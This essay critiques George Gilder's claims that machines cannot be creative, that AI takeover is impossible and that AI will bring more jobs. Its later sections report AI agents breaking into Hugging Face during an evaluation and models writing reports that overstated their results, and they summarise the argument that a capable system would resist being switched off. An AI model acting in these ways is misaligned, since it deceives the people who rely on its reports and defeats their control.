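The argument's weak point is its claim that we can know our own reasoning is sound. The logician Gottlob Frege thought his axioms were plain truths of logic, until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. A careful mathematician can see only that if F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and F can prove this conditional too. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added that a person might be equivalent to some system without being able to find out which one, and so could never write down the Gödel sentence that was supposed to distinguish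 them from it.

Turing had answered this kind of argument before Lucas made it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he granted that every particular machine has limits, but said that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has none. He added that people often answer questions wrongly too, and that outdoing one machine on one question does not mean outdoing all machines at once.

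Gödel was more careful than Gilder. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human mind could ever solve (or both). Gilder takes the first possibility as proved and doesn't mention the second. Gödel hoped and believed that the mind does surpass machines, but he did not think his theorems were enough to prove it. The philosopher Koellner likewise stresses that Gödel did not argue from the theorems to the conclusion that "the mind cannot be mechanized". Wrigley, in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, also rejects Penrose's argument.

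### Surprise and creativity

Gilder's second argument doesn't need Gödel. He gave it in a 2018 *Wall Street Journal* interview, which Econlib, an economics website, quotes at length:

1. Information is surprise, as Claude Shannon showed.
2. Creativity is surprise too. If it weren't surprising, "we wouldn't need it."
3. Machines are deterministic, so "a surprise in a machine is a breakdown."
4. So machines cannot create.

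Shannon, an American mathematician, founded information theory in 1948. In his theory, an event of probability p carries −log2 p bits of information, a quantity now called its surprisal. A fair coin landing heads has probability 1/2 and so carries 1 bit, while an event that was certain to happen carries none.

AlphaGo is a good test because it produced a surprise while working properly. Hardly any expert would have considered its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, and a professional commentator first suspected a mistake. The network that DeepMind had trained on human games put the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. Its surprisal was therefore log2 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, slightly more than that of 13 heads in a row. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players came to admire the move.

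Surprisal always depends on whose expectations supply the probability, so the move could be surprising to other observers even if, as Gilder could say, it didn't surprise AlphaGo. A program that prints the digits of π is completely deterministic, yet each digit carries about 3.3 bits for someone who can only guess it. Determinism removes surprise only for an observer who knows the program and its input and has worked out the result. Turing made the same point in 1950, writing, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency."

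The link between surprise and creativity is weak as well. Shannon estimated that long passages of English carry around 1 bit per letter, because readers can guess much of what comes next. Random typing on 26 letters and a space bar carries log2 27 bits per character, or about 4.8. By this measure, a page of random typing holds more than four times as much information as a page of Shakespeare. In Go, a pointless stone in the corner could easily have been more surprising than move 37. *Lawful Creativity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also disputes the inference that the most unexpected acts are the most creative.

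Gilder partly recognizes this problem when he dismisses the randomness in Google's machines as "minus information". Noise on a telephone line does subtract information. If the line flips each bit of a random message with a probability of 11%, the received bits are as unpredictable as before, but each carries only about half a bit of information about the message. But if randomness doesn't count, Gilder can't equate information with surprise. He also needs a way to measure whether a surprise is valuable, which Shannon deliberately left out of his theory.

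Surprisal can therefore measure how far something departs from a stated set of expectations, but not whether it is good, and creative work has to be good as well as new.

A better version of Gilder's argument would use the work of Chaitin, a founder of algorithmic information theory. The theory measures the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A deterministic program provably can't print anything that contains much more information than the program and its input do, which sounds like Gilder's claim that nothing new comes out of a machine. But by the same measure, human mathematicians have also added almost nothing to the axioms of mathematics, because a short program that lists every possible proof from those axioms will eventually print any proof they have found.

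Chaitin sees Gödel's theorem as good news about creativity. In *Gregory Chaitin*, an interview for Why Are We Here?, he calls it the first step towards "a mathematical theory of creativity". Gilder relies on this idea in *Gaming AI*, but the Independent Institute, in an otherwise friendly review, complains that he never explains why computers can't be creative in Chaitin's sense. In *Proving Darwin* (2012), Chaitin models living things as programs that improve through random mutation, with an imaginary oracle to remove mutants that would run forever. This model gives Gilder's argument little support, because its new ideas come from the randomness that Gilder dismisses.

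### From "consensus engine" to "surprising outcomes"

A few months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Gilder told the journalist Vish Gain that it was "not fundamentally creative. It's a consensus engine." He said its answers were "programmed from the past". This describes part of the technology well. A model trained to predict the next word learns what people usually write, and without further training it tends to produce the same. But developers also reward models for correct answers, which can favour a solution that most people would never have tried.

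Gilder sounded different at the COSM conference in November 2025. According to Mind Matters, he said that creativity "is measured by surprise" and that AI was "going to produce all sorts of surprising outcomes". Taken literally, these statements imply that AI will be creative. He probably didn't mean that, since he also said that AI "enhances us" and gives people new opportunities. If he meant that people supply the surprise and AI is their instrument, the remark is compatible with what he said about ChatGPT. That reading is harder to defend when the machine comes up with the surprising step itself.

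### Mathematics in 2026

In summer 2026 Gilder wrote that new skills and technologies entail creativity, "measured by surprising anomalies rather than by voluminous averages". Three mathematical results from that year test this standard fairly well, because mathematicians had tried and failed to reach them and a proof is either correct or not.

The first concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only very slightly faster than the number of points, and a consensus engine would presumably have given the same answer. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

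By July someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Under the conjecture, any function built from polynomials that meets a simple condition can be undone by another polynomial function. This turns out to be false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the example is extremely quick to check but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. Surprisal alone cannot capture that combination, since most things a blind search is unlikely to find are worthless.

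Then in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he told Zvi Mowshowitz that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

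The Riemann proof also bears on Gilder's argument from logic. One can write a program that searches for a counterexample to the hypothesis and stops if it finds one. Turing showed that no general method can determine whether any given program will stop, but a machine helped prove that this one will run forever. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a program did much of the judging that Gilder reserves for human oracles. People still had to confirm that the Lean statement was the Riemann hypothesis and trust Lean's axioms, so the result does depend on human judgement, though much less than Gilder describes.

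Gilder could reply that people chose the problems, two of which were posed by Riemann and Erdős, that people built and trained the models, and that how the primes are distributed matters to people, not to Claude. All of this is true, and in the Riemann case a person also chose the approach, but it supports a narrower claim, that machines have so far worked mostly towards goals that people gave them. Andrew Wiles didn't pose Fermat's Last Theorem, and he learned his mathematics from other people, yet nobody denies that his proof was creative. If finding a proof is creative when a person does it, Gilder needs a reason why it isn't when a machine does. He claimed in 2018 that "machines are not capable of creativity", and the results of 2026 are strong evidence against that.

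### The premise about consciousness

Both of Gilder's arguments rely on a premise about consciousness that comes from neither Gödel nor Shannon. "Thinking doesn't produce consciousness," he said in the Hoover Institution interview. "Consciousness produces thinking." If consciousness isn't physical, and only a conscious being can think, then a machine made of switches can't think, no matter what it proves. This is why he assumes that the oracle must be a human mind and won't count a machine's surprises as creative.

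The Independent Institute's reviewer also sees this as the crux, arguing that machines with general intelligence are possible if minds are the product of material forces, and impossible even in principle if minds are not. The second claim doesn't follow. Even if human consciousness is something beyond physics, machines without it can still prove theorems, including some of the hardest, just as AlphaGo could win without an interpretant.

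Gilder also argues directly against materialists. In a passage quoted in *Google Verses Gödel*, he writes that by using their own consciousness "to deny the significance of consciousness in minds, they refute themselves". This would work against someone who thought consciousness did nothing, but most materialists think it does a great deal and is something the brain does.

Gilder has promoted the views of Federico Faggin as a positive theory of consciousness. Faggin, a physicist, led the design of the first commercial microprocessor, released in 1971, and later ran Foveon, the camera-sensor company Gilder wrote about in *The Silicon Eye*. Faggin's book *Irreducible* (2024) treats consciousness as a quantum phenomenon at the most fundamental level of nature, according to its publisher, Collective Ink. Faggin and the physicist Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano start from the fact that nobody can copy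 an unknown quantum state or learn everything about it by measuring it. Experience seems private in a similar way, and they propose that a system in such a state experiences it. Anyone can copy an ordinary computer's memory bit for bit, so on this theory no program is conscious.

The resemblance is interesting but doesn't show that the two are the same. A quantum computer's states can't be copied either, so the theory seems to leave room for conscious machines of another kind. Robinson is also sceptical in *Irreducible by Federico Faggin*, a review for *Philosophy Now*. Faggin is an awkward ally for someone who thinks that a machine lacks consciousness by definition. In a passage quoted by Beshara Magazine, he concludes that consciousness must be a property of elementary particles and that "Everything in the universe must be conscious". That would include the particles in a microchip, so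 Faggin has to explain why particles add up to a mind in a brain but not in a chip.

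## Why Gilder expects no superintelligence, no takeover and more jobs

Gilder's optimism about AI depends on his claim that machines cannot create. Robert J. Marks made the connection explicit in the 2020 conversation about *Gaming AI* that Mind Matters published, and said he thought Gilder agreed with him. Filled out a little, the argument is:

1. Superintelligence could arise only from software that writes better software, which writes better software again, and so on.
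2. Writing better software takes creativity.
3. Computers cannot be creative.
4. So superintelligence cannot arise.

Gilder told the Hoover Institution that machines "don't know anything", so AI remains a tool and can't usurp the people who use it. He said a takeover was impossible in principle, however powerful the machines became.

The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 are already strong evidence against the premise about creativity. The premise about writing better software is also doubtful, because much progress in software comes from trying many small changes and keeping the ones that score better, which a program can do without anything Gilder would call creativity. His argument hardly needs the opening premise, since he could say that a machine without creativity would not be superintelligent, however it came about.

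### How much AI research AI can do

AI companies now use agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, for part of their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Udinmwen points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the results were very uneven. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

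Researchers choose what to hand over to agents, so these figures don't mean that agents do 46% of OpenAI's research. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Researchers handed over very little high-level planning. OpenAI said that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, which is fairly close to Gilder's picture of humans as oracles.

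*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that supports him more directly. The group asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, though their experiments used thousands of dollars of computing time. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew of the method.

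This is only one task, but it is very nearly the step that Marks said machines could not take. His argument implies that they will never take it. A score of 15% is consistent with that, but it is also what one would expect from a skill that is still developing, and the doubling of OpenAI's figure in seven months fits the second explanation better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the evaluation group METR, that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

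Gilder had another reason for doubting that AI could become general. "AI is application specific, essentially," he told Marks, who had noticed that DeepMind was talking less about general intelligence. Gilder's description fits AlphaGo, which could only play Go, but not the general-purpose models that now write software, prove theorems and help design proteins. He added that all computers are ultimately application-specific, which is hard to reconcile with his own account of Turing. In the Hoover interview he credited Turing with "a universal computer architecture", and a universal computer can run any program that another computer can run.

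### One brain and the whole internet

Gilder thinks people who compare minds to machines underrate the brain. He told Marks that mapping all the internet's connections took about a zettabyte (10^21 bytes) of data until a couple of years before they spoke, and that mapping one brain's connections would take about as much. Yet the brain runs on 12 to 14 watts, while the internet needs gigawatts.

The power figures are roughly right, though most estimates for the brain are nearer 20 watts. The zettabyte looks far too large for a map of connections. In ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), Kurzweil put the brain at about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses, the connections between them. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so recording both ends of a synapse takes about 74 bits, or just over 9 bytes. Recording every synapse would take roughly 10^15 bytes, a millionth of Gilder's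 figure.

His number probably refers to microscope images. Researchers at Harvard and Google published images of a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 2024, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes (1.4 × 10^15 bytes). A brain has more than a million cubic millimetres, so imaging all of it that way would produce a zettabyte or two. If one counts physical links instead, Gilder's comparison understates the brain. The internet joins tens of billions of devices, most of them by one or two links, so it has thousands of times fewer links than the brain's hundred trillion synapses.

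But energy use measures how efficient a system is, not what it can do. Gilder's example in the Hoover interview was Garry Kasparov, who played chess on 12 to 14 watts against a computer that supposedly drew gigawatts from cloud data centres. Kasparov lost to the computer, Deep Blue, which stood in two cabinets and could not have used anything like a gigawatt, the output of a large power station.

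Energy limits AI when it becomes too scarce or expensive. Its supply and price affect how fast companies can build data centres, but a computer can use far more energy than a brain and still be cheap to run. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running a one-kilowatt computer for 24 hours costs $2.40. Kurzweil argues in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that computing each bit takes so little energy that machines can keep improving until they far exceed biological intelligence.

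### The argument with Ray Kurzweil

Gilder calls Kurzweil a friend, and they have been arguing since at least 1998. That autumn, William Dembski, a mathematician and proponent of intelligent design, moderated a discussion of Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* at Gilder's Telecosm conference at Lake Tahoe. Dembski (2021), in *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, recalls that Kurzweil expected people to upload their brains to computers within about thirty years, and that those who refused would end up as "pets" of the new intelligences. Jay Richards of the Discovery Institute edited a 2002 book, also called *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, which collected essays by Kurzweil's critics and his replies.

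Much of the dispute is about consciousness. Gilder accuses Kurzweil of explaining it away as a by-product of computation. This seems unfair, since Kurzweil said in the ISCID discussion that one could call it the most important question of all. Kurzweil thinks no objective test can settle whether something is conscious, because an observer can measure only behaviour and the workings of the brain or machine. He expects people to accept machines as conscious once they behave convincingly enough, but he called this a "political and psychological prediction" and did not claim their acceptance would settle the matter.

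Kurzweil also pointed out, as Turing had, that a deterministic process can be unpredictable. Richards relied instead on free will, arguing that we experience our own freedom directly and should trust that experience over any theory that denies it. His argument might show that people are free, but it doesn't show what an unfree machine would be unable to do.

Gilder has also described Kurzweil's outlook as "a substitute vision" for people who have lost their religious faith. Kurzweil replies that he started studying trends in technology for a practical reason, to time his inventions. But his book includes a dialogue in which he tells Bill Gates that "we need a new religion". When Gates asks whether it has a God, Kurzweil answers, "Not yet, but there will be." Gilder's description is understandable, but it has no bearing on whether the forecasts are right.

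Gilder and Kurzweil met again, by video, at Gilder's COSM conference in 2019. According to Mind Matters' *Tech pioneer Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by convincing people in conversation that it was human, and that people would connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s. Gilder asked how far we were from collecting everything in Kurzweil's brain. Kurzweil said this would require going inside the brain, which he also expected in the 2030s.

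The panel that followed was sceptical. Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil’s Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?* reports that Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, warned, "If we extrapolate exponentials, we can be exponentially wrong". In Mind Matters' *Monthly Archive October 2019* (2019), the computer scientist George Montañez objects to Kurzweil's remark that AlphaGo Zero had needed no information about Go, pointing out that people had to define the system's incentives.

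A year later Gilder told Marks that Kurzweil's statements were "becoming increasingly modest", because Kurzweil now said the singularity would improve people without displacing them. But Kurzweil had already written in 2005 that people would merge with their technology and that the machines "will be us".

Kurzweil's record so far is mixed. His 2005 book expected researchers to finish reverse engineering the human brain by the late 2020s, and they are nowhere near doing so. His forecasts of what machines could do have been much more accurate. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), experts once expected human-level AI to take a century, while Kurzweil predicted it for 2029. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, although Kurzweil has in mind a longer and harder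 test. Gilder was right to doubt that anyone would soon copy a brain, but AI has advanced without needing to copy one.

### The "Indian summer" of 2020

In the same interview, Gilder said that AI was in an Indian summer, a warm spell before winter. An AI winter is a period when progress slows and funding collapses. Mind Matters cites the software engineer Brendan Dixon, who says that a promising wave of AI has appeared about once a decade since the late 1960s and that each failed on real-world problems.

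The AI winter Gilder forecast in 2020 has not come. ChatGPT appeared two years after the interview, and both investment in AI and its abilities have grown enormously since. Gilder gave no date, so a collapse in funding could still prove him right in a sense, but anyone who acted on his forecast in 2020 would have missed the largest boom in the field's history. His reasoning was also weak. When Marks asked why he expected an Indian summer, he answered that the singularity was a delusion. Even if it is, AI could keep improving and making money for a long time without one.

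He now sounds much more hopeful. Mind Matters reports that at COSM in November 2025 he forecast "superabundance" over the next five to ten years.

### Goals without consciousness

Gilder dismisses the people who warn of an AI takeover. Many of them met in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. "They forgot Gödel," Gilder told the Hoover Institution. *Conversations, debates, and panels*, a page on the philosopher David Chalmers's website, lists Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as members of one panel at the meeting.

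Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) give the best-known arguments for taking the danger seriously, and neither depends on consciousness. In these arguments, a system pursues a goal if it predicts what its possible actions would lead to and chooses the ones that serve the goal. A chess program does this when it protects its king. Bostrom argues that a very capable system could have almost any goal, including one its makers never intended. Whatever the goal is, the system will usually be more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and has more money, computers or influence. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist being switched off. Russell gives the example of a robot that has to bring someone coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

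Gilder doesn't really answer this. He says that AI does "jobs that human beings define", as Montañez said of AlphaGo Zero, but Russell's worry is that people will define the job badly and that a machine could then do exactly what they asked. Calling AI a tool doesn't help much either, because these tools now act for hours without anyone directing each step. Gilder's best reply would be that a machine without creativity could never be capable enough to take over. If true, that would answer Bostrom and Russell, but it makes the case against takeover only as strong as the case against machine creativity.

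In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). An unconscious system can clearly do damage, although a break-in is far less than a takeover.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) gives some support to Gilder's view. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims it had not intended was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. Gilder gives a similar reason, but he thinks the limits are permanent, while METR's own researchers reported a month later that important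 abilities were improving rapidly.

### The danger Gilder does see

Gilder told Gain in 2023 that he worries about AI because people "worship it and defer to it". He thinks they will stop trusting their own perceptions because AI supposedly has all the answers.

This is a reasonable fear, and it doesn't depend on his philosophy. In Epoch AI's experiment, for example, the models that failed to match the human training method also wrote reports that overstated their results, so a manager who trusted the reports would have been misled. Deference may become a bigger problem as AI improves, since people have little reason to check a system that is nearly always right.

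It could also undermine Gilder's confidence about takeover. If people hand over enough decisions, they may lose control even if no machine seizes it. Russell has a similar worry in *Human Compatible*, that people who let machines run their civilisation will forget how to run it themselves.

### More technology, more jobs

Gilder argues technology that makes people more productive also makes them more employable. "We get employed because we're productive," he told Gain. He expects robots to take over manual work that most people dislike. In banking or teaching, he thinks AI can perform the function but shouldn't make the decisions, which take a creative mind.

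History mostly supports Gilder's expectation of more jobs, since two centuries of machinery have not produced permanent mass unemployment. But higher productivity doesn't guarantee more jobs in any one trade. Suppose ten designers each become twice as productive and their firm cuts its prices. If customers then want twice as many designs, the firm still needs ten designers. If they want only 50% more, it needs seven or eight. The others have to find work elsewhere, which has usually been possible because customers spend what they save on other things and machines could not do all the new work. Gilder assumes there will always be such work because, in his view, only people can create.

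He also told Gain that there are "more entrepreneurs and fewer workers". Perhaps he means that employees will become entrepreneurs, but not everyone who loses a job can start a successful business.

The Independent Institute (2021), summarising *Gaming AI*, adds that an industry can't prosper by making its own customers obsolete. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but a single company can still profit from replacing its workers, because most of its customers work for somebody else.

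Gilder strongly opposes a guaranteed income, the usual proposal for a world without enough jobs. He said in 2018 that "our capitalist culture would collapse" if everyone received support without having to grow up and face life's challenges. The economist David Henderson, who quotes this on Econlib, agrees. One of Henderson's readers replied that a basic income could replace existing welfare, which often penalises people for earning more, and could be low enough that most people would still want to work.

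A large American trial gives Gilder a little support. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who received $1,000 a month for three years worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group, a real but modest drop. But the trial can't show how a culture would change if everyone had such an income for life, which is what Gilder fears.

### Wealth measured in time

*Life After Capitalism* (2023) sets out the economics behind this optimism. Gilder holds that wealth is knowledge, growth is learning, and growth should be measured by time prices. A time price is the number of hours someone has to work to buy something, calculated by dividing its price in money by the hourly wage. Gilder credits the idea to the economist William Nordhaus. Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley applied it widely in *Superabundance* (2022).

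Suppose a bicycle costs $300 when a worker earns $15 an hour. Its time price is 20 hours of work. Years later, the bicycle costs $400 and the worker earns $40 an hour. The dollar price has risen by a third, but the time price has halved to 10 hours.

Time prices are a clear and useful way to compare living standards across long periods, because they avoid adjusting for inflation. But they work only for people who have a wage. If AI halves the price of everything and also puts someone out of work, a time price based on the average wage will show a large improvement that the person can't enjoy. In his account of the 2019 COSM conference, Gilder describes a broad version that divides GDP by hours worked. GDP includes profits as well as pay, so that measure could rise even if all the gains from AI went to the owners of companies.

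Another difficulty is that if wealth is knowledge and machines can discover new things, wealth can grow without workers learning anything or becoming more valuable to an employer.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the matter. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Hiring of young people there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that at least part of the decline had another cause.

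Gilder is right so far that AI has not caused mass unemployment. The American gap is still worrying for his theory, because under it young workers should be gaining from tools that make them more productive. At COSM in 2025 someone asked him what a 22-year-old should do, and he recommended following a passion and mastering the tools needed to pursue it. This is decent advice, but it helps less when someone can't get the first job in which people usually learn a trade.

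The Remote Labor Index tests more directly what AI can replace. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

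Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on most projects, and a freelancer who uses such a model may well earn more. Gilder told Marks that AI would relieve people of "rote work that is really below human capabilities", but these projects include architecture, product design and animation. If the score keeps rising, employers will increasingly be able to buy the finished work without hiring the people AI was supposed to make more productive.
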